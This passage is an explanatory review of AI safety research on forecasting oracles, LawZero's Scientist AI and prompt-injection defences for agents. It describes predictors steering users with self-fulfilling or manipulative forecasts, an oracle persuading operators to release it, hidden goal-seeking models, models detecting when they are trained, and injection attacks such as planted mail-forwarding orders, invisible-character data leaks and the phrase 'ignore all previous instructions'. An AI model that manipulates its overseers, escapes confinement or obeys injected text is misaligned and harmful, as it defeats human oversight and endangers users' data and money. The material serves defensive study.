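A forecast affects the world through what people do about it, so the user could ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster would say that the wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements stay true whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues show that conditioning on the responses restores a unique correct answer if the listed responses cover every way the forecast affects the outcome. Listing them is easy when one government makes one decision, but the founder would need a separate forecast for every combination of funding, effort and anything else the announcement might change.

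Conditional forecasts also create a new opportunity to mislead. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm that can be applied to a choice between two suppliers. Suppose the first delivers on time with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25, and the user picks whichever has the higher forecast. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it is honest, the user picks the first supplier and the expected score is −0.69. If it reports only 0.2 for the first supplier, the user picks the second, whose failures are easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The user never orders from the first supplier, so the false forecast is never tested.

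Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and score each on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the user towards a more predictable supplier, because that makes the task equally easy for every predictor. Hudson proves that, with suitable rules for combining the forecasts, the user chooses the best option in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no predictor could gain by changing its own report. The main proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, training on this relative score also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

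### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start from a more pessimistic assumption. They imagine an oracle that is perfectly confined but so capable that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. They also give it the highest possible reward for escaping.

Their counterfactual oracle occasionally gives an answer that no person ever sees. In these "erasure" events, an automatic system stores the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and its operators shut it down before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

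R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². A manipulative answer can't raise this reward. When people read the answer the reward is already fixed at zero, and when the reward depends on the answer there is nobody to manipulate. The oracle does best by reporting the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

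Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast made it partly self-confirming, because the actual profit was then 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast, the self-consistent forecast is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But the network learns to answer 6, since a forecast of 10.5 would give it a squared error of 20.25 in an erased episode. When the public reads the forecast of 6, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in the erased episodes and stayed above zero in the public ones.

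The network learned nothing from the episodes in which people used its answers. If operators erased one answer in a hundred, collecting a thousand training signals would take about 100,000 questions. A machine must also be able to score the answers. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must give the treatment in the erased cases and let the automatic system record the result. If the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question and reading its reply, the first oracle's best answer takes that reply into account and no longer describes a world without forecasts.

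Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, checked the design with a causal influence diagram, a chart with one node for the system's decision, one for its reward and others for relevant facts about the world, joined by arrows that show what affects what. The system can have an incentive to control a fact only if a path of arrows leads from that fact to its reward. It can act on that incentive only if a path also leads from its decision to the fact. *Agent Incentives* (2021) combined the two requirements into one test of whether a path runs from the decision through the fact to the reward.

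For an ordinary question-answering system, such a path exists. The answer affects the state of the world, and the state of the world determines whether the answer earns a reward, so a trusted system could profit by predicting a bankruptcy and thereby causing it. The counterfactual oracle breaks the path in a different place depending on the episode:

| Episode | Answer affects the world | World affects the reward |
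|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No, the reward is always 0 |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer erased | No, nobody reads it | Yes |

The oracle therefore never has the incentive and the influence at the same time. The proof covers what the reward encourages, which is not necessarily what a network has learned, and Everitt, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such diagrams represent the system as a competent maximiser of its reward. The diagram also has to match the real installation. If an engineer looks at an erased answer, or the oracle can tamper with the automatic marking, the real system has a connection that the diagram omits.

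Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, builds on the 2012 idea of restricting the answers. Its operators write a short list of answers they consider safe, such as the names of companies on a stock exchange, and ask which share will do best over the next week. They act on the answer, then reward the oracle according to how well its pick ranked. Because people read every answer, the oracle can learn from every question, including ones that are hard to score automatically. For example, a funder could ask which of several research projects is most promising, fund the oracle's choice and a random one, and base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice turned out.

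If the operators chose the list of answers well, no answer on it can persuade anyone to release the oracle, but an answer can still make itself true. If investors rush to buy the share that the oracle names, its price rises. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against questions in which naming an unlikely outcome would make it likely. They also require the oracle's reward to depend only on the current question, since a series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful message. Such a message can also form if two oracles each supply half of a ten-part yes-or-no code and the operators can't check the first half before they read the second.

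### Reporting a range instead of choosing a number

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual oracle answers the wrong question. Someone who asks for a forecast will read it, so the assumption that nobody reads it is false. The founder would learn her chances in a world where neither she nor her investors had consulted the oracle. How much this matters depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. It hardly matters for tomorrow's weather, but in the company example the gap was between 6 and 7.8.

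Heitzig would still ask about the real world, but would have the oracle report a set of probabilities so that it doesn't choose the answer. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C. Announcing a set containing one number has the same effect as announcing the number, so f({p}) = g(p). Let the baseline a = f(∅) be the chance of success if the oracle declines to answer.

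It might seem enough to require that f(C) lies somewhere in C. But {0.1} and {0.9} both pass that test and have no number in common, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The useless answer "anywhere from 0 to 1" passes as well. Heitzig's stricter condition starts from the fact that a founder who hears a range may settle on any part of it and act on that. The set must contain exactly the chances that could result:

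C = { f(C′) : C′ is any part of C, including none of it }

The right-hand side can be written as F(C). Enlarging C can only add members to F(C), so by the Knaster–Tarski theorem the equation has a smallest solution, which the oracle reports. The construction starts with the empty set, which gives F(∅) = {a}. Applying F again gives {a, g(a)}, and further rounds add any new chances that the enlarged set makes possible, sometimes with extra steps to include the limits that the values approach. If the announcement doesn't affect the outcome, every round returns the same single number, which is the ordinary forecast.

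The result can be an awkward scatter of points, so Heitzig also gives a version that reports an interval. Three assumptions make it easy to compute:

- g is continuous.
- g never falls as p rises, so a more confident announcement never lowers the true chance.
- The reaction to a range always lies between the lowest and highest reactions to the single numbers in it. Heitzig calls this "no overshoot".

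The answer is then the interval between the baseline and the value that g reaches when applied to it again and again. With the founder's g and a baseline of 0.4, the values run

0.40 → 0.31 → 0.23 → 0.17 → 0.14 → 0.12 → … → 0.10

and the oracle reports "between 0.1 and 0.4". Suppose that the founder and her investors act on the middle of any range they hear, which satisfies the third assumption. The middle is 0.25, and g(0.25) is about 0.18, which is inside the reported range. If they fix on the top of the range instead, the chance becomes 0.31, and if they fix on the bottom it becomes 0.1. No reading of the range produces 0.35. That value is there only because an interval can't have gaps.

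The assumptions exclude many of the cases that make performative prediction interesting. The second assumption rules out self-defeating forecasts, such as those for traffic and Covid-19. A smallest set still exists for these cases, but it may be uninformative. If the government does nothing when it hears no forecast, the set for the Covid-19 example is {0, 1}, which means only that the wave is either certain to come or certain not to. Heitzig's own version of the founder example breaks the third assumption, because wide ranges unsettle the founder and pull the outcome back towards 0.4. The smallest set then consists of the interval from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40.

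The report also depends heavily on the baseline, the estimate of what happens without an answer. With the same g, a baseline of 0.79 gives a report of 0.1 to 0.79, and a baseline of 0.81 gives 0.81 to 0.9. A small error in the baseline could therefore turn an encouraging report into a bleak one.

The report of 0.1 to 0.4 also leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig defends this because someone who starts from the baseline and keeps updating would never reach them. The founder might still like to know that a confident forecast would have brought in the money she needed. Heitzig also offers a broader rule that includes every self-consistent number, but for the founder it gives 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to help her decide much. He leaves open which rule is better. Either rule takes the choice among self-consistent numbers away from the oracle, but people still have to choose the rule, once and in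 advance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) likewise leaves any choice among self-consistent answers to separate software with written, auditable criteria. Heitzig proposes the smallest set as one such criterion.

Every version of the method needs estimates of f for announcements the oracle will never make. Only the announcement it does make leads to an outcome anyone can check. A counterfactual oracle's erased episodes could roughly supply one of the missing numbers, the baseline, because they record what happens when nobody hears an answer. The predictor would have to estimate the rest from its own model of how the founder and her investors would respond. Heitzig lists how to make these estimates as an open question.

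## Training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

Heitzig's calculations assume a predictor that honestly estimates how people would respond to each possible announcement. Scientist AI is a proposal for building such a predictor and for limiting what it can do. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero launched with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

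Bengio and colleagues, who set out the formal case in July 2026, worry mainly about "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They trace it to two stages of training. A language model first learns to imitate text by people, who often write to persuade others or protect themselves. Developers then reward the model for answers that people like.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three parts: the actions available to a system, its preferences about outcomes, and its intelligence. Methods for confining an oracle mostly limit its actions. LawZero wants to limit the system's actions, use training to remove its preferences about outcomes, and leave its intelligence unrestricted. It compares this kind of system to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall regardless of who is sleeping under the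 tree.

### One claim, from the inbox to the answer

The assessor in this design is a neural network called the Predictor, surrounded by ordinary software. The email with the false account number illustrates the three stages that Bengio and colleagues describe. The probabilities in this example are invented.

The first stage, contextualisation, rewrites text so that every statement in it is true. For example, "The supplier's account number is 4471" may be false, so the Predictor instead receives "An email received on 3 March gave the supplier's account number as 4471", which is true whoever sent the email. Only direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven results are stated as plain facts. Everything else is recorded as a claim, with its source and date. The same rule covers the training data and any documents that arrive later. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine the internet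 filling up with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them, but the Predictor should only learn more about the people who make them.

In the second stage, the Predictor estimates the probability that the plain statement is true, given the records. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior:

Q(y | x) ≈ Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement, x is the context, Dₙ is the training data and Q is the network's answer. The prior, P₀, spreads weight over a broad range of possible causal explanations of the world and gives more to simple ones. Each explanation gains or loses weight according to how well it accounts for the data, and Pₙ is the resulting weighted average of their predictions. Nobody can compute Pₙ exactly, so the network approximates it.

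The network can answer immediately or use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might account for the evidence. For the email, it might propose "someone other than the supplier sent this". The Predictor then estimates a probability for each proposed statement and combines the estimates. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.25 that an impostor sent the email, in which case the number is certainly wrong, and a probability of 0.96 that the number is right if the supplier sent it. The probability that the number is right is then 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.72.

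Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. During training, this forces the network to keep estimating whether people's claims are true, not just whether people would make them. The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to an untrusted prover whose arguments a trusted verifier checks.

In the third stage, separate code called the Scaffold decides what to release. It contains a gate, which LawZero calls a guardrail. For a harm H that people have specified, the gate asks the Predictor how likely H is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the system stays silent. It then compares the two on a log-odds scale:

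Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

If Δ reaches a set threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead of a number. Suppose the harm H is a payment to a thief. Without an answer, the user might pay, and the chance of harm is 10%. A user who sees 0.72 would probably call the supplier, which cuts the chance to 4%. Releasing the answer lowers the risk, so the system returns the number.

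LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the gate withholds a prediction. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but the gate estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets "noprediction". If the chance of harm without an answer were 2%, Δ would be about 3.0, meaning the answer would multiply the odds of harm by 21.

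None of this moves any money. If the Scaffold also ran an agent that proposed the payment, the gate would have to assess that action too. The agent's goals and permissions would be written in code that people can read, separate from the Predictor's weights.

### Which training methods the design forbids

Limiting permissions doesn't stop a predictor from steering people through self-fulfilling answers, so LawZero also restricts how developers may train it.

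A training process has consequence invariance if it never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of the effects of its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. Bengio and colleagues apply this requirement to the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice between saved versions.

| Step in training | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Fit the Predictor to a fixed set of past records | Yes |
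| Ask it what would follow from an action, or from one of its own answers | Yes |
| Reward answers that users approve of | No |
| Use reinforcement learning on the results of its answers | No |
| Reward it for expected accuracy after release | No |
| Keep whichever version forecast best after release | No |
| Add later outcomes to the records for a new training run | Yes, as ordinary observations |

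The last row still lets new versions learn from a world that earlier versions had influenced, even though no single run rewards that influence.

Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Imagine relabelling the future by swapping outcomes that the prior treats as equally likely, while leaving the past alone. Training is consequence-invariant if no such swap changes how it treats a Predictor:

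ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Here σ is the swap, Qₜ is the Predictor after t steps, and ν is the probability that training moves from one Predictor to the next. A process that rewarded Predictors for bringing about one of two equally likely outcomes would behave differently after a swap, so it would break the rule.

They illustrate the idea with a number that moves one step up or down at a time. Forecasts affect the movement, so announcing any chance of an upward step between 25% and 75% makes that the true chance. A Predictor could therefore steer the number to 5 with accurate forecasts, by announcing 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above. To meet the definition, a Predictor must be unchanged when up and down are swapped, so it must push down at −3 exactly as hard as it pushes up at 3. The Predictor steering towards 5 fails because it pushes up at both. A Predictor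 steering towards 0 passes because the swap leaves 0 where it is. The definition therefore excludes only the preferences that some available swap would expose.

Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the property is hard to test for from outside, and that the exact relation between the mathematical definition and the plain rule is still unresolved. LawZero plans to keep forecasts about the Predictor's own influence out of the reward by asking, during training, what would happen if the Predictor gave each of several answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

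### The safety bound

Even with the right target and no forbidden reward, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability of this. They first choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They count a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind its gate would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers. They use the posterior Pₙ to calculate these log-odds.

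Next, they sort all possible Predictors into bands by loss, a measure of how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior's. Members of one band are about equally inaccurate. At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the highest fraction of dangerous networks in any band when weights are random, before training. C_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band. If at most one starting network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines of algebra that average over the bands, so the result is only as strong as the argument that R_shell and C_bad are small.

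The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. To do severe damage to 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 crucial messages to each of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. In a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) made a similar estimate for the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, random play finds a winning line with probability 10^−200.

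Bengio and colleagues note that the chatbot figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume errors are independent. But dependence between errors could change the figure greatly. If a single misconception, such as a belief that flattery is harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, the dangerous fraction would be 1%. Their more detailed version of the bound counts only independent errors, and there they acknowledge that the dangerous fraction can be much larger if harmful errors line up with the directions in which networks vary most easily.

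The Go example also shows that rarity alone doesn't stop training from finding something. Winning strategies are extremely rare among random ones, yet training finds them because every win is a signal that points towards more wins. Much therefore depends on C_bad, which Bengio and colleagues expect to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards danger. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as fit to the data.

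A forum discussion titled *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that predicts best is likely to be a goal-seeker, because goal-seeking is a more general method than any collection of rules of thumb. One reader objected that this assumes an advanced agent that is already confined, whereas developers normally fit a model to past observations and then extrapolate. The 2026 paper argues instead that a hidden goal-seeker would have to misreport harm on many questions to achieve anything, which would raise its loss. The design reserves a minimum share of the training questions for harm so that such errors show up in training. This is a good reason to expect honesty from a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly, but a weaker reason to expect it from a real one, which will match the posterior only imperfectly.

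Nobody can compute either factor directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks from random starts, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. This search could refute the claim that R_shell is small if it found many dangerous networks, but it could not confirm the claim, because the claimed fraction is far too small to show up in a sample.

Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can rely instead on the weaker result that, with enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior and inherits its safety. This result still assumes that the posterior's answers are safe in total, but many answers that each pass the gate could add up to a large risk.

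### When the posterior underestimates a danger

The safety bound measures the Predictor against the posterior's probabilities, so it gives no protection if those probabilities are too low. Suppose three theories fit the data, with posterior probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Under these theories, the chance that a proposed action causes harm is 0.01, 0.20 and 0.90, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.10, but if the second theory is true, the real risk is twice that.

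*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for an upper bound on the real risk of an action. It describes a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. The most pessimistic member's risk estimate is always at least as high as the correct member's. A gate that used this estimate would never underestimate the risk, but it would block almost everything if the committee included far-fetched theories. The gate therefore has to account for how plausible each theory is.

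The simpler result covers observations that are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The gate multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its estimate of harm and picks the theory with the largest product. In the example, the products are 0.007, 0.050 and 0.045, so the gate picks the second theory and uses that theory's estimate of harm, 0.20, as the risk. After enough data, the true risk never exceeds the gate's estimate, but the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

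An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, the gate ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.1, the second theory stays, because 0.25 / 0.95 is about 0.26, and the third goes, because its share is 0.05. The gate then uses the highest risk estimate among the theories it kept, which is again 0.20. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk stays at or below the gate's figure at all times, provided that

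α < δ × P(true theory)

where P(true theory) is the probability that the true theory had before any data came in.

This condition was restrictive in the paper's experiment. An agent played a slot machine with ten arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features added to the payout, and all 1,024 possible lists were equally likely at the start. The machine exploded if a payout went above a certain level, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. A 95% guarantee required α to be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005.

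Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls for each of several gates. With α near zero, the gate blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the gate usually underestimated the risk from arms that had a 50% chance of exploding and rarely blocked anything, so the agent often died. At intermediate values, the gate did about as well as one that used the plain average risk. The toy agent was therefore useful mainly at settings where the guarantee was weak or absent.

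Both results assume that the true theory is among those considered and that someone can compute the posterior probabilities. The 2024 paper leaves open how to compute them for realistic theories, how to limit excessive caution, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate. The gate in the 2026 design uses the Predictor's averaged estimate with a safety margin, rather than the estimate from the most pessimistic plausible theory, so the 2024 guarantee does not apply to it.

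### Whether reports match internal beliefs

A network's output might differ from what it represents internally. Researchers call the problem of finding out what it represents "eliciting latent knowledge". This problem is acute for language models because they have learned to produce what a person would say. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, describes the aim of Scientist AI as producing what is probably true instead.

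With contextualisation, a user can ask about a company's statement ("a company said that its product is safe") or about the product itself ("the product is safe"). This helps only if the plain form, without the attribution, comes to mean that something is true, even in fields such as politics or business where the training data has few verified facts. Bengio and colleagues expect that it will, because one fact can explain many records. For example, if a compound has a certain property, that accounts for measurements, papers and translations by people who never met. Training a network to explain all these records economically should therefore encourage it to represent the fact itself.

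However, a rival meaning could fit the records just as well. In an example from the 2024 paper, a variable means in one theory that harm has occurred, and in another that someone has recorded that harm occurred. While the recording works, the two theories make identical predictions, so more data doesn't help to choose between them. When the recording fails, the wrong theory fits the data better. The cautious gate partly addresses this by continuing to consider both theories and treating tampering with the records as a harm in itself.

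In the 2025 talk, Bengio accepted that Scientist AI doesn't fully solve the problem and argued for a weaker property. He treated the Predictor as answering "true", "false" or "unknown". At worst, it would answer "true" or "false" only for conclusions that people could have worked out, and "unknown" for everything else. A user would then learn nothing from "unknown" but could trust a confident answer, and a gate could refuse any action whose safety was unknown. Most questions about future harm have no certain answer, so Bengio would ask whether the probability of harm lies in a given range, such as 0.90 to 0.95. That question has a definite answer given the data and the prior.

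This trust in confident answers is justified only in the limit, as data and computing power grow. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still give confident but wrong answers to some rare questions. These errors would matter little if users asked questions at random, but an attacker would search for them.

The Explainer also gives people statements to inspect. These statements feed into the final probability, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. The statements would not reveal beliefs that no sentence can express. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on the safety bound, since a network with such a hidden belief would still need many coordinated errors to cause serious harm.

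When an audience member at the talk asked which part of the programme was most likely to be difficult, Bengio named the risk that the Predictor's statements drift from their ordinary meanings. The 2026 paper proposes checking for this with paraphrases, translations and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they attribute a claim to someone.

### What the argument leaves out

The whole design depends on contextualisation, but Bengio and colleagues give requirements for it rather than a finished algorithm. Software would have to sort an enormous body of text into verified facts and claims, and any false claim written in the plain form used for facts would look like an observation. The design treats text as a claim by default, which reduces that risk but leaves fewer verified facts to learn from. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, so LawZero would have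 to train the Predictor from random weights.

The data must also not be adversarially chosen. At Bengio's talk, someone pointed out that attackers who knew about the method could plant text designed to exploit it. Bengio replied that doubtful material would enter the data only as a record of who said what. That should help against a false claim on a website, because the claim being true is only one possible explanation of why someone wrote it. The 2026 paper acknowledges that this doesn't help against an attack that distorts the training data as a whole or fools the contextualisation software.

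The formal argument doesn't cover prompt injection either, though there are reasons to expect the Predictor to have some resistance to it. The email ordering the assistant to forward all mail would become a record that its sender had asked for this, and the Predictor is not trained to follow instructions. LawZero expects familiar tricks such as "ignore all previous instructions" to be much less effective, but says this needs more study.

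The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes, interactions between several Predictors, or agents built on top of one. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), lists several of these limits but also quotes a LawZero director calling Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for guarding frontier systems, which goes well beyond what the paper establishes. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) more cautiously treat the Predictor as one layer among several. For example, before an agent installs a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the flaw, interrupts an essential service or introduces a new vulnerability. Ordinary permissions, independent checks and human approval would still apply.

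Outside criticism has come mostly from online forums. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, which seems to respond to an earlier version of the proposal, argues that even honest advice can lead to dangerous agents. If a user asked how to cure cancer, the system might list steps that include building an agent to do the work. The gate might withhold such an answer if it predicted the harm. Fornasiere and colleagues would also bar public users from asking how agents would behave, including what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. This would block some dangerous requests, but also many harmless requests for expert advice.

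The essay's other main objection is that nobody can work out causes from passive data alone, so a system that never acts can't do science well and will fall behind systems that act. A commenter replied that some useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people are usually right about the causes they describe. The author answered that a system relying on these assumptions would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science.

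Bengio and colleagues respond to a similar objection by letting the Scaffold search databases and use tools under written rules, while keeping feedback out of the Predictor's training. The Predictor could also learn about causes from records of past experiments. Something other than the Predictor would have to run any new experiments, and a Predictor in a loop with software that acts is part of an agent.

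LawZero does not appear to have published measurements of a trained Predictor's accuracy or honesty, or of how much useful work the method sacrifices. Its *Research* page listed none in late November 2026, though it also omitted the July paper and so may be incomplete. The page describes an experiment on ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used one of the disturbances, dropout, in training, so the researchers raise the possibility that a model could detect when it is being trained. If a Predictor could do that, its honest answers during training would be weaker evidence that it would answer honestly in use.

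## Making the plan before reading untrusted content

LawZero would have to train its Predictor from scratch. Developers can use existing language models to get a narrower kind of separation by changing the order in which an agent works. In a plan-then-execute agent, a planner model sees only the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes every step before the agent opens an email or a web page, and ordinary software then runs the steps.

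For the invoice task, the planner might write:

```
emails  = search_mail("supplier invoice")
details = extract(emails, ["account number", "amount"])
pay(details.account_number, details.amount)
show_user("Invoice paid", details)
```

The second line calls another language model, the assessor, which has no tools. The assessor reads the emails and returns two values.

The plan fixes the control flow, meaning which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. The planted instruction to forward all mail still reaches the assessor, which may well try to follow it. But the assessor can only return text for the two fields, and no step in the plan sends mail. At worst, the software copies the instruction into the payment form, and the bank rejects it.

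Attackers can still manipulate the data flow, meaning the values that pass from one step to another. The email with the false account number still works, because the plan is to pay into whatever account the assessor reports. Whoever wrote the other email could adapt by ordering the assessor to report a different account number. A fixed plan limits attackers to the kinds of action that the user's task requires, and this task requires a bank transfer.

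*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder example. A user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has one call that reads the calendar and one that sends an email to the boss's address. Text in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can alter the entire message.

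The protection this gives depends on what the planned actions can do. Even if a file assistant commits to using only search and move commands, an injection could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. If a user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, hidden text in that email could make the assistant look up extra confidential information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues still expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness with this method, because strangers' messages should rarely determine what it does. The plan only has to be flexible enough for requests such as telling all of the user's regular collaborators about a holiday, where the planner doesn't know in advance how many emails the agent will send.

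### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They describe six patterns for agents with narrower abilities, all based on the rule that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

- In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results.
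- In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of actions first, and later results can fill in values but can't change the list.
- In map-reduce, a separate model reads each document and returns a tightly restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice, and a further step combines the answers.
- In the dual LLM pattern, a privileged model plans and uses tools but handles untrusted text only through named placeholders, while a quarantined model without tools reads the text itself.
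- In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes the plan as a program that can call tools and quarantined models.
- In context-minimisation, the system deletes the user's prompt from the model's input once it has served its purpose, so that instructions hidden in the prompt can't affect the final answer.

The patterns overlap. Code-then-execute is a more general form of plan-then-execute, and the four-line invoice plan is really a small example of code-then-execute because it calls a separate model to read the emails. Simon Willison, a programmer who proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023, praised the paper for accepting that agents must give up some tasks. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Willison (2025) argues that designers should assume that anyone who gets text into a model's input controls everything the model outputs, including its tool calls.

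*IPIGuard* (2025) represents the plan as a graph rather than a simple list. Each node is a tool call, and the arrows show which calls need the results of others. The planner leaves unknown values blank until those results arrive.

### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

Functions for searching mail or making a payment have fixed meanings, so a planner can predict roughly what they will do. But an agent that operates a computer through its screen has to click at coordinates, and the same click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is at that spot. Such agents normally look at a new screenshot before every action, which seems impossible if everything is planned in advance.

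In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether planning in advance works for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They adapted CaMeL, a code-then-execute system from Google DeepMind, but left out the labels and policies that CaMeL can use to restrict data. Their planner never sees the screen. It writes one complete program with branches for the situations it can foresee, and the program calls a vision model whenever it needs information from the screen.

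The planner is instructed to build the program from three repeated steps: observe, verify and act. In the paper's plan for the task "Browse the natural products database", the program observes by prompting the vision model to describe the screen. It verifies by having a language model compare the description with a prediction, such as "we are on the desktop", and return OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. It then acts by following the branch for that result. If the desktop is showing, the program opens a browser. If a website is already open, it tries the site's search box and falls back on a general web search if the results look irrelevant. It also checks for cookie notices and tries several descriptions of the "accept" button.

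Such plans are much longer than those for AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tools. The averages per plan were:

| | AgentDojo | Computer tasks, basic instructions | Computer tasks, observe-verify-act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 11 | 40 |

Roughly half of the steps in an observe-verify-act plan are fallbacks that a given run never uses. Only 9% of the branches in these plans depended solely on values inside the program, such as loop counters, compared with 79% in the AgentDojo plans. The other branches in the observe-verify-act plans depended on tool output about the screen or about earlier actions.

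Foerster and colleagues point out that people can inspect or approve a complete plan before anything runs, which they can't do with an agent that decides one screen at a time. This makes oversight easier when the plan is as short as the one for the invoice. A 213-line program with 40 branches would take even a programmer a while to check, and users may not reject bad plans even when they can inspect them.

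### What the success rates compare

Foerster and colleagues tested their design on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. They report that the design retains "up to 57%" of the performance of frontier models and improves smaller open models by "up to 19%". Both figures compare several attempts by the plan-first agent with a single attempt by the undefended agent.

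Without defenses and with a limit of 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the tasks that OSWorld can score automatically. Foerster and colleagues then ran the plan-first version on those 109 tasks. It solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, which is the 57% reported above, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. Foerster and colleagues describe best-of-five scores as an upper bound. Such a score is realistic only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded and the failed attempts do no harm. The second condition is reasonable for changing a font size but not for paying an invoice.

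Even the 28% is hard to interpret. It may be a somewhat low estimate of what the design retains, because the undefended agent might fail some of the 109 tasks on a second try, and the plan-first version might solve some that the undefended agent missed. On the other hand, the 15-step limit held back the undefended agent, which had an overall success rate of 37.7%, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps.

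The 19% comes from UI-TARS, a small open model:

| Tasks solved | Undefended, one attempt | Plan-first, one attempt | Plan-first, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
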